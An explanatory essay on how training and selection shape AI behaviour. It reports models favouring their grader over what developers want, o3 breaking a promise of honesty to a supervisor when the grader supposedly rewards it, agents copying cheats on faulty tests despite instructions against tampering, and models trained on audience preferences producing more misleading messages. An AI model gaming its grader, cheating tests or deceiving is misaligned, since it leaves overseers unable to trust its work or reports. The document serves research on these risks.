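Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in training. If they are spread evenly over ten tasks, a habit useful for only one task gets at most 1,000 attempts' worth of practice, and if they are spread over 1,000 tasks, it gets at most ten. A strategy that works on every task can get up to 10,000 in both cases, provided that what the model learns about using it on one task carries over to the others.

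*Physics of RL* models this idea mathematically. It classifies each attempt by whether the AI reasons about how to get reward. In every task, the AI has a separate level of skill with each approach. Training makes the more successful approach more common, as in replicator dynamics, but each skill also improves with use. An approach that starts with an advantage can therefore lose if the other improves quickly enough.

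With a single task, reward-seeking wins if it starts out more effective and the local habit does not catch up too fast. It can also win from an equal start by improving faster. With many tasks, practice on one may help with others. Variety favours reward-seeking if it starts out more effective on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as local skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more variety it needs to win. In the model's simplest version, each tenfold fall in its starting probability multiplies the required number of tasks by roughly the same factor.

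The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. One is that an AI that gets better at a task without thinking about reward gets no better at it when it does think about reward. In practice, the same programming skill would probably help in both cases. One reader also objected that the model attaches no penalty to skills, and pointed out that some general skills, such as arithmetic, are not reward-seeking.

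*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, and van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several models and training methods. Its purpose resembles that of the Price equation, but it also yields predictions. One is that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

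Doing what the user asks also works across many environments, so this prediction does not by itself imply that models will become reward-seekers. The two strategies earn the same reward whenever the grader agrees with the user. Suppose the grader and the user disagree on one attempt in 100, and a model then gets the full reward for following the grader and nothing for following the user. Under replicator dynamics with a step size of 0.1, reward-seeking would take about 4,600 rounds to rise from 1 to 50 per cent, or about 460 if they disagreed on one attempt in ten. These figures leave out differences in skill and transfer, but they show why a rare grading error can matter in long training.

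### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for a way to distinguish a model that does what its grader rewards from one that does what its users or developers want. The two behave alike when everyone wants the same thing, so the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what each party wants and compared how the copies behaved.

For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. A copy that uses the marks its grader supposedly prefers is following the grader. To instil these beliefs, Højmark and colleagues trained each copy on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, half about the grader and half about OpenAI's leadership. They did not state the preferences in the task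 instructions, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

Højmark and colleagues needed a second party because their first attempts, with documents about only one, had failed. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style of code. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Such an inference is harder to draw when two parties are in open conflict. They checked the new method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

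They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards completing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader supposedly rewards honesty, leadership prefers completing the task |
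|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Believing that the grader would reward breaking the promise roughly doubled the odds that the earlier version would break it, and raised the odds for the later version almost 70-fold. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model also followed the grader's supposed taste in code more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some sets than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

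Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared the ordinary gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to exploit flaws in tests. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the trained version by 86. Learning to cheat on tests seems to make a model more responsive to its grader in general.

These results are hard to explain by fixed habits alone, since a look-up table of good actions would not change in response to a document describing the grader's preferences. The results show that a model can come to rely on its beliefs about reward, but not why it does so. This is consistent with Turner's argument, which was only that reward need not become the goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding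 modification, so the deceptively aligned model that Hubinger and colleagues described would also count.

Newer models provide further evidence that such beliefs affect behaviour. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally represents how easy a training environment is to exploit. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This representation of the grader therefore helped the model score well, so one would expect training to strengthen it.

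A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide. The two versions of o3 mentioned their grader at similar rates, in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, even though they responded very differently to the invented documents.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The study was a project for a training course and tested a different model, so it does not overturn the result for o3. If the framework of van der Weij and colleagues is right, a difference in how varied the two models' training was might explain why the results differ.

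## Selecting and copying agents that are already trained

A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, but selection can continue. People keep some of its answers and discard others, prefer one model to another, and build new agents from old ones. Agents can also copy each other. These processes differ greatly in how much of a success they preserve.

### Keeping the best of several answers

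In best-of-N sampling, a program puts the same question to a model N times, scores the answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose that one answer in ten is good and the scoring is always right. The chance that 16 answers are all bad is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 per cent, so the program finds a good one about 81 per cent of the time. The winning answer may stay in use, for instance as part of software, but selecting it does not change the model, whose next answer still has only a one in ten chance of being good.

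If the scoring is imperfect, drawing more answers also creates more chances for a mistake. For example, one answer in a hundred might be bad but so persuasive that it scores higher than any good one.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the program keeps a good one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 16 | 70% |
| 23 | 73% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

Beyond about 23 answers, the risk of drawing a persuasive bad answer outweighs the benefit of drawing more. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the method as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If scores follow a bell curve and those of incorrect answers vary widely, more draws can make the result worse. Lucky firms outlasted skilled ones in Denrell and colleagues' model for a similar reason.

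With a fairly accurate scorer, the gains may just be slow. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports on language models that check other models' answers to mathematics problems. With one checker, best-of-N sampling solved 46.7 per cent of 30 competition problems with 32 answers per problem, 50 per cent with 64 and 53.3 per cent with 128, so each doubling of the number of answers solved one more problem. With another checker and an easier set of problems, the figures were 59.6, 60.8 and 60.6 per cent.

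### Training a model on its own best answers

Developers can make success last by training the model on the answers they keep. The retrained model then produces new answers, and the cycle repeats. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) notes that many methods for teaching models to reason collect their training data this way.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested the cycle on planning puzzles with Qwen3 4B, a small open model. In one type of puzzle, Blocksworld, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. Each version attempted 1,000 tasks, and a program checked its plans. The researchers pooled the correct attempts from all versions so far, kept the attempt with the shortest plan for each task, and trained the next version on the attempts they kept. For comparison, they trained a second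 series of versions without selecting the attempts.

| Version | Tasks solved, with selection | Tasks solved, without selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52 | 52 |
| First | 110 | 71 |
| Second | 132 | 82 |
| Third | 149 | 84 |
| Fourth | 142 | 84 |
| Fifth | 154 | 79 |

Most of the gain came from selection. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that the second series improved a little because the model became more familiar with the notation and better at following instructions. With selection, the model also solved harder tasks. The original version mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth found many of up to 35 steps. As in the example of the twenty practices, later versions built on what earlier ones had got right.

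Inheritance was imperfect, though. The fifth version was trained on correct plans for 356 tasks but solved only about 154 in an average run. The researchers also measured success on the same tasks that supplied the training data, so part of the improvement might not carry over to new tasks.

Corrêa and colleagues proved that this procedure is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for any other. Under REINFORCE, an attempt with a reward of 0 leaves the parameters unchanged, so discarding the failures and training on the successes changes the parameters in the same direction as REINFORCE does. Anyone who chooses which outputs a future model trains on is therefore acting as its grader, perhaps without knowing it.

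Repeating the cycle does not help for ever. In Blocksworld, progress slowed after the third version. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that models first improved and then got worse when each round used the same amount of filtered data, and that increasing the amount each round mostly prevented the decline. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that, in linear regression, filtered retraining can help at first but eventually pulls the model's estimates towards those built into the verifier, including its errors.

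Useful variety can also disappear by chance. Suppose that one in ten of a model's correct answers uses an unusual method. If developers keep ten correct answers at random, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them uses it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning also reduces variety systematically, through biases in which answers it selects and how strongly it reinforces them.

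### Evolving the program around a model

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that evolves this program while leaving the model unchanged. The system starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks parents from the archive, and each parent edits a copy of its own code. The new agents then attempt programming tasks, and the system archives those that can still edit code and discards the rest. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

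The agents inherit code, their edits supply the variation, and their scores affect which of them become parents. The archive keeps weaker agents, so the search can pass through a temporary decline before reaching better ones, which Alchian's grasshopper could not do. A version of the system without the archive performed worse.

The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the newer system replaces proof with testing. A change that exploits a flaw in the tests would count as progress. The agents cannot change how the system chooses parents or maintains the archive, but some later systems let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

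An agent with a mediocre score may be a better parent than a high-scoring one if its code is easier to improve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Behaviour can spread even if nobody changes the model or the program around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, about four fifths of them running on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited tampering with tests or writing special code for them, and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the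 faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of their members' earlier submissions, where code that passed the tests was marked as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

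Vaid planted the same cheat in different records to find out whether the label mattered. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still copied them.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be true. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, or they may simply learn from it a method that passes the test. The first explanation fits the results for 68 agents who worked alone and learned only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of them cheated without seeing an example. The second helps to explain why agents also copied rejected cheats.

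The agents' parameters never changed, so they could inherit behaviour only through the text they read. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 against 32 per cent, so the habit mostly did not carry over beyond the conversation.

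Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. It reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

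Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments cannot show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use, because every task contained a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. If developers trained a later model on accepted submissions, a cheat could pass from the shared record into the model's parameters. Vaid leaves open whether this would produce lasting misbehaviour.

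### Does competition favour selfish AI?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between countries will favour selfish AI systems. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. His argument starts from Lewontin's conditions. AI agents vary, and new ones resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs and imitate their rivals. Some designs also spread more than others.

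These conditions alone do not favour selfishness, so Hendrycks adds reasons why selfish agents would spread faster. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will generally achieve more. An agent that has become essential to a company's operations is harder to switch off than one that is easy to replace. Hendrycks expects that even if some developers build unselfish agents, others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he cites the move from programs whose rules people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that even their developers do not fully understand. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems were selfish.

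In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs also meet the conditions, but people control their breeding and have made many breeds obedient and gentle. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, whereas people choose which AI systems to develop and release. They do not claim that this makes AI safe, since people also breed fighting dogs.

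They also point out that developers borrow ideas from many sources and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, so AI systems, unlike most animals, do not form separate family lines that change gradually. This weakens the comparison with biology more than it weakens the warning, because harmful practices can also spread by imitation.

Boudry and Friederich add that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, regulators set standards, and accidents are expensive. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Competition may not have the same effect on AI if customers cannot see the danger or if the harm falls on other people.

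Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who warned in 2026 about AI systems capable of evolving, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepted a similar distinction but argued that uncontrolled evolution is further off than they suggest. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can also go wrong, because people can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare disasters. For example, 10,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, though they acknowledge that this ability did not itself evolve.

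Both sides agree that AI systems that reproduced and competed outside human control would be dangerous. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable criteria for deciding when a system is capable enough of evolving to need controls.

### What customers select and what successors inherit

Most customers who choose an AI product have no direct say in its successor, unlike dog breeders, who choose which animals to mate. Customers' money helps the developer grow, and the product's popularity encourages rivals to copy it. The developer builds the next version from existing code, training data and methods, and sometimes from the current model's parameters, so traits that customers never noticed can carry over with the ones they paid for.

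Developers can also remove a trait on purpose. Suppose that products that flatter gain 10 per cent more users with each new version, while the number using other products stays constant. If developers find and remove the tendency from one flattering product in ten at each new version, the number of people using flattering products is multiplied by 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 each time, and flattery slowly disappears. If they remove it from only one in twenty, the factor is 1.045, and flattering products' share of users approaches 45 per cent. Whether a harmful trait spreads therefore depends on how quickly developers correct it as well as on how many users it attracts.

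Users can affect later models more directly through what they publish. Corrêa and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on text from the web, which by then included text generated with GPT-3. People are more likely to publish answers they like, so their choices act as a reward that no developer designed. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this reward could work against a model's safety training.

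In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training language models on the messages an audience prefers. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model, simulating the audience, compared pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained each model on the winners. They then had each trained model compete against its original version and measured how many of the trained model's messages contained misrepresentation or disinformation.

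| Model and task | Wins against original version | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama, sales | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Llama, elections | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama, social media | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. But popularity and dishonesty did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more popular, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

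These results support Hendrycks's concern that competition can reward deception, but not his stronger claim that selection favours selfish systems. A misleading sales pitch benefits the seller, but it helps the model spread only if the seller keeps using that model or others copy it. For selection to favour selfish systems in Hendrycks's sense, a trait such as being hard to switch off would have to keep a system in use, and developers would have to pass the trait on to its successors.
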